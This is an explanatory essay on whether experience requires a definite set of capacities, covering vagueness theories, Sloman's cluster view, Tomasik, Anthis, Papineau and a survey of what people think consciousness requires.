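# Is there a definite number of capacities that a being needs in order to have any experience at all?

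## What the question asks

Human beings have experiences, such as feeling pain, seeing colours, tasting coffee and worrying about tomorrow. Most people who study the matter think that apes and dogs have experiences too, and that plants have none. There is much less agreement about other beings. Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, counts octopuses, fish, frogs, late-stage human foetuses and some patients in a vegetative state among the doubtful cases.

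Philosophers and scientists who want to decide such cases often look at what a creature can do. Many of their theories tie experience to one or more capacities, such as a system's ability to learn flexibly, attend selectively or monitor its own states. These theories raise the question of whether there is a fact about how many of these capacities, or which ones, a being needs to have any experience at all. Some philosophers think there is no such fact. Aaron Sloman, for example, takes "conscious" to name a loose cluster of capabilities. Others think it is indeterminate which of several brain properties the word refers to, or that experience itself has no sharp boundary. Their opponents hold that the question has a definite answer, which science or metaphysics may find.

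### Experience, and the least of it

A being has subjective experience, or phenomenal consciousness, when there is something it is like to be that being. The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974). Nobody has defined it in simpler terms that satisfy everyone, and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, prefers to define experience by examples. A reader can look around the room, pinch the back of one hand, and think about whom to bring back from the dead. Experience is the obvious property that the sights, the mild pain and the thoughts have in common. Other things that go on in a mind seem to lack it. Schwitzgebel's examples include knowledge that a person isn't currently recalling, the processing that turns light on the retina into seen shapes, and the small adjustments that keep a person upright while walking.

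Chin finds three levels of generality in Nagel's discussion: the fact that an organism has experience at all, what it is like to be a member of some species (a bat, say), and what it is like to be one particular individual. The dispute about required capacities concerns only the first. A biologist might be unable to imagine a bat's experiences and still be right that bats have experiences.

Minimal experience is the least that counts as having any experience. It could be a faint feeling of warmth in a creature that never thinks about the warmth and forgets it at once. The creature need not have a concept of itself. Chin notes that many philosophers and scientists think newborn babies, monkeys and dogs have experiences but doubt that they have a concept of themselves. Schwitzgebel counts a system as conscious if it is sometimes in a conscious state, so a dog in dreamless sleep is still a conscious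 being in this sense.

Whether a being has any experience is a different question from how rich its experience is. An adult listening to an orchestra presumably has a far richer experience than a fish does, if a fish has any, and one can rank such experiences from poor to rich without ever reaching a case where it is unclear whether there is experience at all. John Searle, whom Chin quotes, compared consciousness to an on/off switch that, once on, works like a rheostat, or dimmer. Searle may be wrong about the switch, but his view is coherent. So is the reverse view, that experience does not come in degrees and yet has unclear cases. Arguments that move from "some animals are less conscious than we are" to "for some animals there is no fact about whether they are conscious" therefore need a further step.

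Vague content causes a similar confusion. Someone can picture a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles, or see a line of print in the corner of an eye without seeing which words it contains. There may be no answer to how many speckles the imagined hen has, but as Schwitzgebel points out, picturing it definitely feels like something. A blurred experience is still fully an experience, just as a blurred photograph is still a whole photograph. The question about capacities is whether the presence of experience can itself be indefinite, so hazy images and words on the tip of the tongue do not bear on it.

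### Capacities as requirements and as evidence

Theorists have proposed quite different capacities. Some propose general cognitive abilities (Schwitzgebel cites Merker, Ginsburg and Jablonka, and Birch). Examples are open-ended learning by association, trace conditioning, which is learning to connect a signal with an event that follows after a gap, and matching the body's needs to the opportunities around it. Others propose attention, or a system's representation of its own states.

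Global workspace theory, whose main proponents include Bernard Baars and Stanislas Dehaene, comes up repeatedly in the dispute. A brain does many things at once, mostly through specialised processes that share little information with one another. Sometimes a piece of information, such as the sound of a doorbell, becomes available to many of these processes together, so the hearer can remember the sound, report it, plan around it and walk to the door. A global workspace is a system that makes selected information widely available in this way, and the theory holds that a state is conscious when its information is widely available. Artificial systems could have a global workspace too. Schwitzgebel thinks that availability is a matter of degree. A signal may tend to spread quickly once it passes a certain strength, but measurements of behaviour and brain activity sometimes fall between the usual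 conscious and nonconscious patterns. Snails and jellyfish also coordinate whole-body movements with neural signals, and it is hard to say whether that is enough to count as a global workspace.

A capacity may be on a list because experience requires it or because it is evidence of experience. Fire requires oxygen, for example, but oxygen is poor evidence of fire because it is nearly everywhere. Smoke is good evidence of fire, even though fire can burn without it. Similarly, the ability to report what one feels is excellent evidence of experience but, if babies have experience, not a requirement for it.

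The criteria people ordinarily use to judge whether a creature is conscious are evidence of experience. According to Chin, people consider how closely the creature resembles conscious humans in behaviour and in brain. Behaviour alone does not satisfy them. Chin cites two experimental studies, which Joshua Knobe discussed in 2008, in which people were reluctant to ascribe emotional experience to robots that behave exactly as humans do. When a creature does well on some of these measures and badly on others, observers hesitate because the evidence is mixed, and their hesitation doesn't show that the creature is only partly conscious.

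Suppose an octopus has four of the six capacities on a list. If the six are evidence of experience, the score should affect how confident a scientist is that octopuses have experience, which they may have fully or not at all. If a being needs all six, a score of four means no experience. A looser list could make no single capacity indispensable but count enough of them together as sufficient. It makes sense to ask for a threshold, the point in a series of ever more capable systems at which experience is first present, only if the list is of this looser kind. The same is true of asking whether "enough" means a definite number.

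### How a boundary can be unclear

Philosophers call a word vague when it has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The standard example is "bald". In *Vagueness*, Varzi (2003) notes that Picasso is clearly bald, the Count of Monte Cristo clearly is not, and other people fall in between. He observes that neither the concept nor the way people use it fixes an exact number of hairs. This is vagueness of degree, in which one graded quantity matters and it is unclear how much of it is enough. Many capacities are vague in this way. It is unclear, for example, how flexible learning must be to count as flexible, or how long a gap an animal must bridge in trace conditioning. Schwitzgebel raises such questions about one theory after another and concludes that nearly all of them base experience on something graded.

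A word has combinatory vagueness when its use depends on several conditions and it is unclear how many of them, or which ones, are enough. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* recounts the philosopher William Alston's example, the word "religion". The criteria for a religion might include gods, rites, a moral code and prayer. An activity that meets all the criteria is a religion, and one that meets none is not. If an activity meets a middling number, the word neither applies nor fails to apply. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, credits Alston with the term "multidimensional vagueness" for this phenomenon and Arthur Burks, writing in 1946, with "combination vagueness".

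A single word can be vague in both ways. *Disease as a vague and thick cluster concept* (2016) argues that "disease" is, because no sharp line divides the healthy from the sick on the continuum between them, and because the word has several criteria, some of which a condition can meet without meeting the others. The two kinds of vagueness call for different remedies, since more careful measurement might at least show where a patient falls on one scale, but it would not show how much weight that scale deserves against another.

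The difference also affects how one can argue. The sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap, takes away one grain at a time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* notes that it needs an ordering on a dimension that decides whether the word applies. For the word "bald", heads can be ordered by number of hairs, but creatures with different mixtures of capacities are harder to order. If one animal learns flexibly but hardly monitors itself, and another monitors itself but learns poorly, neither is obviously closer to having experience, so somebody has to choose an ordering before the argument can start.

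Kind indeterminacy is a different problem, in which it is unclear which of several properties a word refers to, even though each property might be perfectly sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* illustrates this with the phrase "the same person". In ordinary life a person keeps the same body and the same memories, so speakers never have to decide which of the two they mean. John Locke imagines a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. We could say that the prince is now in the cobbler's bed, or that he is still in his own bed with the wrong memories. Both answers fit everything people have previously used the phrase to say. Ordinary ambiguity is easier to deal with, since someone who says "bat" can usually explain whether they meant the animal or the sports equipment. Someone who says "the same person" may not have intended either meaning over the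 other.

Past use of the word "conscious" may never have separated a certain pattern of information-sharing from a certain kind of brain tissue. The two go together in healthy adult humans, and the word has mostly been applied to humans.

### Not knowing, and there being nothing to know

Suppose biologists have studied a frog for decades and still cannot agree whether it has experience. There may be a fact they don't know, or there may be no fact of the matter, in which case even complete knowledge of the world would not settle the question.

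A question whose answer is unknown can look the same as a question with no definite answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes relative borderline cases, which a particular method of inquiry cannot settle, from absolute ones, which no possible method can settle. For example, a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index. If that and every further test fail to settle the case, we may suspect that the problem lies in the concept rather than the tests, but this suspicion can be premature. One can find where a snake's tail begins by following the body down from the end of the rib cage, even though "Where does a snake's tail begin?" sounds like a question with no answer. So the fact that nobody can now say whether frogs have experience gives little support to either side.

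The main accounts of vagueness differ over what happens in absolute cases, and the sorites paradox shows why. A one-day-old human being is a child. If anyone who is a child at *n* days old is still a child at *n* + 1 days, then by repeating this step we can conclude that a person of 36,500 days, who is about a hundred years old, is a child. That conclusion is false, so the assumption behind the step must be false too. By ordinary logic, there must then be some number *n* such that a person is a child at *n* days and no longer a child one day later, which hardly anybody believes.

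One response, supervaluationism, treats the vague word as unfinished. Speakers have never fixed exact boundaries for "child", and the word could be made exact in many ways that fit how people use it. Each of these is a permissible precisification. A statement is true if it is true on every permissible precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. The classic source is Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*. The approach is attractive because it keeps the theorems of ordinary logic: "either she is a child or she is not" is true of a borderline teenager, because it is true on every precisification. Its drawback appears in the sorites. "There is a last day of childhood" is also true on every precisification, although no particular day is the last on all of them. Supervaluationists accept the sentence but say they do not mean that there really is a sharp threshold, a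 reply that critics find too convenient.

Epistemicism accepts the sentence as literally true, because it holds that vague words have exact boundaries which nobody can know. Timothy Williamson, its best-known defender, explains the ignorance by a margin for error. A belief that is true only by luck is not knowledge, so one can know that someone is a child at *n* days only if the belief would still have been true a day later. That condition fails on the last day of childhood. The location of the boundary also depends on how a great many speakers use the word, in ways that are very hard to trace, and slightly different use would have moved it slightly.

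Many philosophers object that it would be a miracle if words as rough as "red" or "child" had exact boundaries. Epistemicists answer that people's decisions determine less of a word's meaning than these critics think. They add that some boundaries may be more natural candidates than others, and that a statement that nothing makes true may simply be false. This explains how exact boundaries could exist, but it seems less successful at making them believable for "bald", where no number of hairs looks like a better boundary than the next.

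Other accounts use degrees of truth, let the boundary shift with the conversation, or place the indeterminacy in the world itself. Chin applies several accounts to the sentence "octopuses are conscious". If the meaning of "conscious" is incomplete, the sentence has no truth value until somebody stipulates a more exact meaning, and then it can be true or false depending on the stipulation. If the boundary shifts with context, the sentence has no truth value outside a context. If the indeterminacy is in the world, there is no fact about whether octopuses have experience, and a stipulation would not create one. If epistemicism is correct, there is a fact, but nobody can discover it, even in principle.

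People who believe in a definite answer usually also believe that inquiry can find it. Epistemicism supports only the first claim, and its support isn't specific to experience, since it attributes the same hidden precision to "heap" and "bald". A neuroscientist who hopes to find the threshold for experience needs the second claim as well.

Schwitzgebel suggests that readers who accept epistemicism ask whether "conscious" is more like "green" or more like "in the ground-state orbital", which refers to the lowest energy level of a hydrogen atom's electron. The gap between that level and the next does not depend on how physicists use words. If a similarly sharp boundary separates beings with experience from beings without it, leaving no borderline cases, then it is reasonable to look for that boundary. If the boundary is only as sharp as that of "green", looking for it is no more promising than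 looking for the last green shade before blue.

Most people treat "conscious" differently from words like "bald". Chin remarks that people expect science to reveal more about whether octopuses are conscious, but nobody expects it to discover how few hairs make a person bald. This expectation doesn't prove anything about octopuses, but anyone who compares "conscious" to "bald" has to explain it.

### An invented example with six capacities

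The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose that only six capacities matter to experience: flexible learning, selective attention, self-monitoring, memory for single events, planning, and a global workspace. Suppose also that a being either has a given capacity or lacks it. A being's profile is the set of capacities it has, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible profiles.

Let there be exactly three permissible ways of making "conscious" precise: at least three capacities, at least four, or at least five.

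| Capacities present | Number of profiles | "At least 3" | "At least 4" | "At least 5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 22 | no | no | no |
| 3 | 20 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | 15 | yes | yes | no |
| 5 or 6 | 7 | yes | yes | yes |

Seven profiles count as conscious on every rule and 22 on none. The other 35, those with three or four capacities, are indeterminate. "Some number is the threshold" is true on every rule, because each rule specifies a number. But "the threshold is three" is true on only one rule, and the same goes for four and five. A person can therefore agree that some number is the threshold and consistently deny that any particular number is the threshold.

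An epistemicist would instead say that one of the rules in the table is correct, but that nobody will ever know which. If the correct rule were "at least four", for example, exactly 22 profiles would go with experience and 42 would not. A scientist who believes the answer can be discovered would agree that one rule is correct and would hope to find out which.

New clear cases can shrink the indeterminate region. In *From Quantifying Vagueness to Pan-nifty-ism*, Ganesh (2021) builds a mathematical model in which an observer starts with some clear cases and some clear non-cases, and the borderline zone is whatever lies between their scores. If everybody came to regard some creature with four capacities as a clear case of experience, the rule "at least five" would no longer be permissible, and the number of indeterminate profiles would fall from 35 to 20. But it is hard to say what would entitle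 anyone to regard that creature as a clear case.

The table simplifies real cases in at least two ways. Actual capacities come in degrees, so many animals would have no definite profile. The table also gives an exact list of permissible rules, whereas ordinary usage hardly settles whether "at least two" should be on it. Philosophers call this second difficulty higher-order vagueness, meaning that it can be unclear where the unclear cases start.

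So far only the number of capacities has mattered. A fourth permissible rule could require at least three capacities, including selective attention. Of the six profiles with exactly five capacities, the five that include attention still count as conscious on every rule. The sixth lacks only attention, so it fails the new rule and becomes indeterminate. The number of capacities alone therefore no longer determines a profile's status, although the totals hardly change (6 profiles are now conscious on every rule, 22 on none and 36 are indeterminate). The claim "some number is the threshold" is also no longer true on every rule, because under the new one a being with three capacities can qualify while a being with five does not.

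## The view that "conscious" names a loose cluster of capabilities

The invented example assumed an existing list of six capacities. Sloman (2002), in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind*, argues that there is no such list behind the ordinary word "conscious". He notes that people apply the word based on a large, mixed set of capabilities, which might include noticing things, remembering them, directing their attention, having feelings and talking about them. Nobody has settled the limits of this set. Many of these capabilities work unconsciously, as when a listener's hearing picks out one voice at a noisy party.

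His next premise is that no well-defined subset of these capabilities is necessary or sufficient for consciousness. If that is right, "conscious" is a cluster concept, one associated with a loose set of features but no fixed rule for combining them. Questions such as "Which animals have consciousness?" and "How did consciousness evolve?" may then be ill-defined, even though they look like "Which animals have kidneys?"

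Sloman states this conclusion cautiously, with an "if" and a "may", and it depends mostly on the claim that there is no such subset. He supports that claim partly by pointing out that psychologists, brain scientists, philosophers and AI theorists define consciousness in widely different ways, and still argue about whether animals, machines, unborn infants and people with severe brain damage are conscious. When a foetus winces, some observers see pain and others see only a reflex. Watching more foetuses won't settle the question, because the two sides disagree about what would count as evidence.

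This stalemate would arise if the question were ill-defined, but also if it were definite and nobody knew how to answer it. Sloman's account of why words for mental states should be loose gives the view more interesting support.

### Three layers of a mind

Sloman thinks that our concepts of mind depend, without our noticing, on assumptions about a mind's architecture, meaning its components and what each contributes to the whole. He divides the architecture of a complex animal into three layers. The oldest layer consists of reactive mechanisms, which respond automatically to triggers, many of them at once. Deliberative mechanisms evolved later and let an animal plan by considering what would happen if it acted in different ways. The newest layer, which Sloman calls meta-management, monitors and evaluates the other two and can to some extent redirect them.

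Suppose a flea bites a chimpanzee and then the chimpanzee's keeper. If insects have only the reactive layer, as Sloman considers possible, warmth and smell might trigger the flea's jump and bite, and it would never weigh one host against another. The chimpanzee also reacts, by scratching, but it can presumably plan too, for instance to find a companion who will groom it. It is harder to say how much it monitors its own thinking. The keeper scratches, plans to buy flea powder, then notices that she keeps thinking about fleas and makes herself stop. Noticing and stopping her own thoughts requires the third layer. Sloman thinks rats may lack this layer, and therefore some kinds of self-awareness and self-control.

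A flea, a chimpanzee and a human keeper are all aware in some sense, but their awareness is very different. So researchers who define "emotion" or "consciousness" differently may be describing different systems without realising it. This could easily happen to a brain scientist who studies rats and a social psychologist who studies adult humans. It could also happen to two people who both study humans, if their interests lead them to different parts of the same architecture.

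Sloman compares mental words with words for kinds of stuff. After physicists worked out the structure of atoms, people still talked about iron and water, but more exactly, and they could distinguish isotopes, which are atoms of one element with different masses. He expects a good theory of the architecture of minds to similarly turn the loose concept "conscious" into several exact ones, so that scientists could ask questions that have answers. But the comparison holds only in part, because different kinds of minds have different architectures, whereas all matter shares one. An exact concept that suits adult humans may not apply to a newborn baby or a bat, so Sloman thinks it is pointless to ask which exact definition is correct.

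The layers show how a creature could have some of what "conscious" covers without the rest. But they do not by themselves show that there is no fact about whether the flea has any experience. Somebody could accept all three layers and still hold that minimal experience begins with the simplest reactive mechanism, or only with planning. To rule this out, Sloman needs the further claim that experience itself is a bundle of such capabilities.

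Sloman and his collaborator Ron Chrisley say the looseness of "conscious" is worse than ordinary vagueness. The word has combinatory vagueness, as "religion" does, so people may disagree about which features matter as well as how much of them is enough. Two scientists can agree about everything a rat does and everything in its brain, yet reach opposite verdicts on whether it is conscious, because one looks for self-monitoring and the other for a response to injury. They can't resolve this by compromising on a threshold, since they are measuring different things.

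In later work Sloman preferred the phrase "X is conscious of Y" to the noun "consciousness", because the noun suggests one thing that a creature either has or lacks, whereas the phrase requires specifying which creature is conscious and of what. In an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik explains that Sloman considers the concept "polymorphic", meaning that what it amounts to depends on the case. "Efficient" works the same way, since what makes a lawnmower efficient is quite different from what makes a cough medicine efficient. Similarly, a fly, a mouse and a person may all be aware of a moving object, but Sloman denies that there is an answer to whether they are in the same mental state.

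The phrase suits perception better than some other experiences. A person can feel vaguely cheerful without being cheerful about anything, and a very simple creature's faint feeling of warmth might not be consciousness *of* anything either. Changing the wording still leaves open whether that creature feels anything.

### Is a rock a table?

Tomasik holds a simpler and more radical version of the view, in which consciousness is a category into which we sort minds. He compares an ordinary four-legged table with a flat rock on a beach. The rock isn't a table, but if picnickers put their lunch on it, it does what a table does. People could then argue about whether it counts as a table, but they would be arguing about the word. The picnickers already know the rock's shape and what they are using it for, and there is no further fact about whether it is a table.

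Tomasik thinks "Is this mind really conscious?" is the same kind of question. In his view, once someone knows what all the particles in a brain or a computer are doing, they only have to decide whether to call it conscious. He mocks the idea that there is something more to discover by inventing a "hard problem of tableness", in which a philosopher wonders why an object acquires tableness when people eat off it. The parody is modelled on the philosopher David Chalmers's hard problem of consciousness, which asks why physical processes give rise to experience at all.

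Tomasik partly admits a weakness in the comparison. Unlike tables, people have a strong sense of having subjective experience and wonder why they have it. He regards this as something for science to explain, by finding the brain processes that produce the sense and the puzzlement, and he expects the explanation to be difficult but not mysterious. Someone who finds the hard problem convincing will reply that such an explanation covers what people say and believe about their experience but leaves out the experience itself. The example of the rock can't settle that disagreement, because it works only if the explanation leaves nothing out.

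Tomasik also finds it plausible that everything resembles a conscious mind to at least a tiny degree, perhaps too tiny to matter. He imagines a space in which an object's position represents its features, so that similar objects lie close together. Tables form a cluster in this space, and so do conscious minds. Every object lies at a finite distance from the centre of each cluster. Even an atom slightly resembles a table, because it has mass and can be stacked.

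This goes further than Sloman's argument, and the extra step is doubtful, because a thing can resemble something without being a little of it. A photograph of a dog looks more like a dog than a teacup does, but it isn't slightly a dog. Similarly, one could measure how closely a snail's nervous system resembles a human's and still not know whether the snail has a little experience, a lot, or none. The measurement answers that question only for someone who already accepts that "conscious" is a label for similar systems.

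Tomasik thinks the label "conscious" may follow a fairly clean division in humans, because brain-wide broadcasting of information, the central idea of global workspace theory, seems to him to separate the states we intuitively call conscious from the rest quite well. His doubts are about applying the word beyond humans. He imagines a computer program that has learned to tell deciduous trees from evergreens and then receives a picture of a dandelion. The program may well answer "deciduous", since dandelion leaves look more like those of deciduous trees, but nothing in its training makes that answer right. He grants that he might be wrong, and that the everyday concept might match a real division in nature surprisingly well. If so, whether "conscious" is like "table" is partly a question for science. Where science doesn't settle where the line falls, Tomasik would draw it by asking which minds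 he cares about, so for him the choice is partly moral.

### Anthis's argument from vague definitions

Arguments by analogy tend to persuade people who already find the analogy apt. In *Consciousness Semanticism*, Anthis (2022) tries to reach a similar conclusion by a formal argument, without analogies or intuitions. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. People define consciousness by phrases such as "what it is like to be" an entity, and they ask questions such as "Is this entity conscious?"
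2. The definitions are imprecise. They do not sort all possible entities into conscious and non-conscious, even for somebody who knows everything about those entities.
3. The questions imply precision, since people ask them as if each had a correct answer.
4. So the definitions do not fit the way people use the word.
5. A property exists if and only if someone with all relevant knowledge and power could categorise all entities by whether, and to what extent, they have it.
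6. So the property of consciousness does not exist.

Anthis separates two things that people mean by consciousness and denies only that the second exists. The first is what a person picks out by attending to their own mind and thinking "this". The second is a property that many different beings could have, so that one could ask whether an octopus or a computer program has it.

Anthis thinks that even a being that knew everything could not say which entities are conscious, so this view differs from ordinary doubt about other minds. If engineers understood every detail of how a sophisticated AI system works, the phrase "something it is like" still wouldn't specify what they should check to find out whether the system is conscious. Anthis concludes that it is incoherent even to say that a program has a 10 per cent chance of being conscious, because there is no fact for that probability to be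 about.

The argument depends heavily on its definition of existence, as the example of baldness shows. Suppose a barber knows the length and position of every hair on a thousand men, of whom 950 are clearly bald or clearly not and 50 are borderline. The barber can't categorise all thousand, so by the argument's definition baldness doesn't exist. Anthis accepts results of this sort. He says that wetness and brightness don't exist in his sense either, though they exist in the looser sense that everyday talk requires, and that whether someone's uncle is bald depends on how we choose to define the word.

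Anthis also gives a weaker definition, which requires only that the knowledgeable being could categorise the vast majority of entities, and he says that his argument works with both. But the two definitions give different answers for baldness. Baldness exists by the weaker one, because the barber has categorised 95 per cent of the men, which is surely a vast majority, and the figure is close to 100 per cent if teapots and clouds count as entities. The words "to what extent" also support the existence of baldness, because the barber can rank the borderline men by how much hair they have, as long as people agree on how to weigh a thin covering against a bare patch.

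Under the strict definition, one borderline creature would be enough to show that consciousness does not exist, but the claim would then mean little more than that consciousness has borderline cases. Many people who firmly believe in experience could accept that. Under the weaker definition, Anthis has to show that the ordinary idea of consciousness fails for most entities, not just for a few awkward cases such as snails. He believes that it does, and that even someone who knew everything could not categorise any entity, except possibly themselves. This is a much stronger claim than vagueness supports. A vague word normally has clear cases as well as unclear ones, so he needs a separate argument for his claim.

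An imprecise definition also doesn't show that there is no exact fact to find. If epistemicism is correct, even "bald" has a hidden exact boundary. People who reject epistemicism can still think that a rough description may refer to something exact, since people talked about gold for thousands of years before anyone had heard of atomic numbers. Anthis answers that one could discover whether a lump of ore was gold only after people had decided what gold is. He makes a similar point about "star", which once covered any small bright thing in the sky and later came to mean a mass of plasma held together by its own gravity. On his account, astronomers narrowed the word as they learned more, rather than discovering what it had meant all along. Those who think science can find the capacities required for experience read such histories as discoveries of what the words already meant.

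The claim that our questions imply precision is also open to doubt. "Is my uncle bald?" has the same form as "Is this program conscious?", so the form can't be what implies precision. Anthis relies on how people behave: they spend decades researching whether things are conscious, but not whether a raincoat is wet. He would have no complaint if people treated "conscious" like "wet", as a handy word for a cluster of things. He recommends splitting the usual question into what mental capacities the entity has and which capacities we want to count as parts of consciousness. Scientists can investigate the first, for example by testing whether honeybees have mood-like states, while the second is a fairly arbitrary decision. Anthis cites the philosopher David Papineau as an earlier writer who places the vagueness in our concepts, although Papineau argues that the concept doesn't determine which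 of several brain properties it refers to.

### What people think consciousness requires

If "conscious" names a loose cluster, we might expect people who use the word to disagree about what it requires. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*) surveyed 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and 825 US adults chosen to match the population in sex, age, ethnicity and politics. Each person saw one of three words, "consciousness", "sentience" or "agency", and picked from eight capacities the ones they thought it required. 197 of the researchers and 266 members of the public saw "consciousness".

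| Capacity | AI researchers who called it required for consciousness | Members of the public who did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 79% | 88% |
| Perception and awareness | 65% | 87% |
| Subjective experience | 53% | 51% |
| Intelligence | 52% | 53% |
| Motivation and action | 50% | 59% |
| Free will | 49% | 59% |
| Emotions | 36% | 61% |
| Pleasant or unpleasant experience | 32% | 53% |

At least 32 per cent of each group chose each of the eight capacities, but none was chosen by everyone. The most popular choice was self-awareness, which the survey defined as being aware of oneself as an individual. People who think newborn babies have experiences might well not count it as a requirement. Only about half of each group thought that consciousness requires subjective experience, even though most philosophers in this debate use the word "consciousness" to mean subjective experience.

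Dreksler and colleagues offer three possible explanations for that last result. The respondents may have a different idea of consciousness from philosophers, the wording may have failed to convey what subjective experience is, or people may not have thought very hard about it. At this stage they had read only a one-line definition, and a fuller one came later in the survey. Only 6.2 per cent of the researchers who received the email took part. AI researchers are also not specialists in consciousness, so their answers are weak evidence of what specialists believe.

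The figures fit Sloman's picture of a word that different people attach to different capabilities. They do not show that the respondents are confused, since the same people distinguished between agency, consciousness and sentience. Among the public, 43 per cent thought that agency requires emotions, compared with 61 per cent for consciousness and 68 per cent for sentience. Among the researchers, 27 per cent thought that agency requires subjective experience, and about twice as many thought this of consciousness and of sentience. The answers do not test the idea of a cluster directly, because the question was which capacities are *required*, not whether some mixture of them would be enough with none indispensable.

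Disagreement of this kind is good evidence that speakers have no shared list of capacities in mind, but poor evidence that there is no fact about experience. If one person uses "conscious" to mean "self-aware", and a philosopher uses it to mean that there is something it is like to be a creature, the two may give different answers about a dog without disagreeing about the dog. They can clear this up by using different words, but that won't settle whether the dog has any experience, and the survey gives no reason to think that this question has a definite answer or that it lacks one. Even if every respondent had ticked the same three capacities, they could all have been wrong about what experience requires.

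### Experience in one's own case

The main objection to all these arguments is that people know experience from their own case, rather than attaching it to creatures as a label from outside. Someone with toothache needs no definition to know that there is something it is like to have it. Tomasik reports a version of this objection from Adriano Mannino, who says that he knows what pain is because he sometimes has it, and that *this* is what he means by being in pain. If a person can fix the meaning in that way, the question "Does a flea have any experience?" may be definite even if the ordinary word "conscious" covers many things.

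Sloman replies that people can be familiar with something without understanding it. People who see a flash and hear a bang at the same moment suppose they know what simultaneity is, but they couldn't learn from that experience what Einstein showed, which is that whether two distant events are simultaneous depends on how the observer is moving. So a person can recognise some instances of a concept without knowing what it would mean for the concept to apply elsewhere. The example shows that direct acquaintance can mislead, but Einstein had a well-tested theory that explained why the familiar idea failed, and nobody has a comparable theory of experience.

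Tomasik's own answer to Mannino is that we can define "electron" by pointing at one, because all electrons are physically alike, but minds differ. If "this" means exactly the state that one person is now in, no other mind has it, and if it means something more general, pointing doesn't settle how much more general. Schwitzgebel's definition of experience improves on a single act of pointing by using many examples, both of things that involve experience and of things that don't. Tomasik regards it as harmless, but he notes that most of the examples come from human minds, which raises the same difficulty as the dandelion. He also doubts some of Schwitzgebel's negative examples, such as the release of growth hormone. He thinks that if snails might have experience, the parts of the human brain that control hormones might be sentient in some similar sense.

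Anthis makes a related point with an invented word. He draws some shapes on paper, points to one and calls it a "baltad". Nobody can tell which of the other shapes are baltads, and more examples would not help, because he has no hidden definition in mind. He thinks a person who attends to their own experience is in the same position, with one example and no rule for extending it. He shares the intuition that experience is a real property, but he distrusts it because humans did not evolve to judge such abstract matters accurately and tend to believe flattering things about their place in the universe.

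The invented word "baltad" may be a poor analogy for experience, because the shapes on the paper have nothing obvious in common for it to pick out, whereas Schwitzgebel's examples of experience do seem to share something. If they do, a person has more than an isolated example. Anthis's position also has a consequence that is hard to accept. He says that knowing one's own case does not tell one whether a virus or a computer program is conscious, "or even another human". Since he denies that there is a property to discover, his position implies that there is no fact about whether other people are conscious, in the sense at issue. Sloman and Tomasik avoid this consequence, because they can treat other people as clear cases and limit their doubts to creatures that are less like us.

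Sloman answered the objection most directly in 1991, in a passage that Tomasik quotes. He accepted that there is something there when a person attends to their own mind. It feels simple, and as if it must be either present or absent, but he took it to be complex, with parts that other creatures may have in different combinations. His argument about the three layers depends on this claim. If it is true, asking whether the flea has "this" is like asking whether a village with a church and no shop has what a city has. A defender of definite experience will answer that the flea must feel either something or nothing, whatever the parts may be, and that nobody can imagine a case in between.

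## The view that the concept does not choose among several properties

A person with a toothache can think "*this* is what I mean by pain" without knowing anything about nerves. Mannino appealed to such thoughts against the view that "conscious" is only a label. Papineau (2003), in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, accepts that people think about their experiences this way, but argues that these thoughts do not determine which property of the brain they are about. He concludes that for some beings there is no fact about whether they have experience.

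Papineau is a materialist, who thinks experiences are physical or at least completely fixed by the physical facts. His main reason is that physical causes seem to account for every physical event. When someone with toothache reaches for a painkiller, activity in the nerves and muscles fully explains the arm's movement. If the pain were something extra, it would have no effect on the arm, and Papineau knows of nothing else in nature that has causes but no effects. So he thinks pain must be some property of the brain, though it could be a functional property, which depends on what a state does rather than what it is made of.

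### Thinking about experience from the inside

Papineau uses the term "phenomenal concepts" for the concepts people use to pick out experiences by having them. To form one, a person has an experience, or recreates it in imagination, and in effect puts it into the blank in "that experience: ___". He compares this to quotation. A person can refer to a word by putting it in quotation marks, even if they don't know the language it comes from. Similarly, a person can refer to a pain by having it, without knowing that it is a certain kind of brain activity, and they could not discover this by attending to the pain. There is also a general concept of this kind, which covers every experience.

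Phenomenal concepts help materialists explain why people can imagine a "zombie", a being that is physically identical to a human but has no experience. Thinking about a brain in physical terms and thinking about an experience from the inside are separate ways of thinking, so it is easy to imagine the brain without the experience, even if they are the same thing. There is much less agreement about what phenomenal concepts are, as Papineau acknowledges in a later discussion.

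### The silicon double

To find out which property pain is, scientists can ask people whether they are in pain, then look for a property that is present whenever they say yes and absent whenever they say no. This rules out some candidates. Brain activity that occurs only in stabbing pains is too specific, and activity that also occurs when people feel heat without pain is too general.

Papineau thinks several candidates will always be left. Suppose a certain chemical process in the brain occurs exactly when people report pain. The process has a causal pattern that one could describe without mentioning the chemistry. In humans, the chemistry and the pattern always occur together. For experience in general, further candidates include higher-order thoughts (thoughts about one's own mental states) and a form of attention.

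Scientists could not find out which property pain is by questioning a being that has one candidate property without another, because they would already have to know which property pain is to interpret the answer. Papineau imagines a double of a human being whose brain has the same pattern but is made of silicon. Someone pricks the double with a pin and asks whether it hurts, and the double says that it does. It would say this whether or not it felt anything, because the pattern it shares with us controls its speech. Its answer reports a pain if pain is the pattern, but if pain is the chemical process, the double makes the same sounds without being in pain.

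A human patient would pose the same problem if surgeons had replaced the pain mechanisms in the patient's brain with silicon parts that worked identically. Papineau trusts the reports of ordinary people only because ordinary people are alike in all the relevant properties. When they say they are in pain, they have every property that pain might turn out to be.

So far the argument shows at most that nobody could find out whether the double is in pain. Papineau agrees that it would be a mistake to infer directly from this that there is nothing to find out. He adds the premise that phenomenal concepts refer to whatever they serve to track, which is human experience. In humans, the chemistry and the pattern are present in exactly the same cases, so a concept that tracks one also tracks the other, and nothing could have tied it to one rather than the other.

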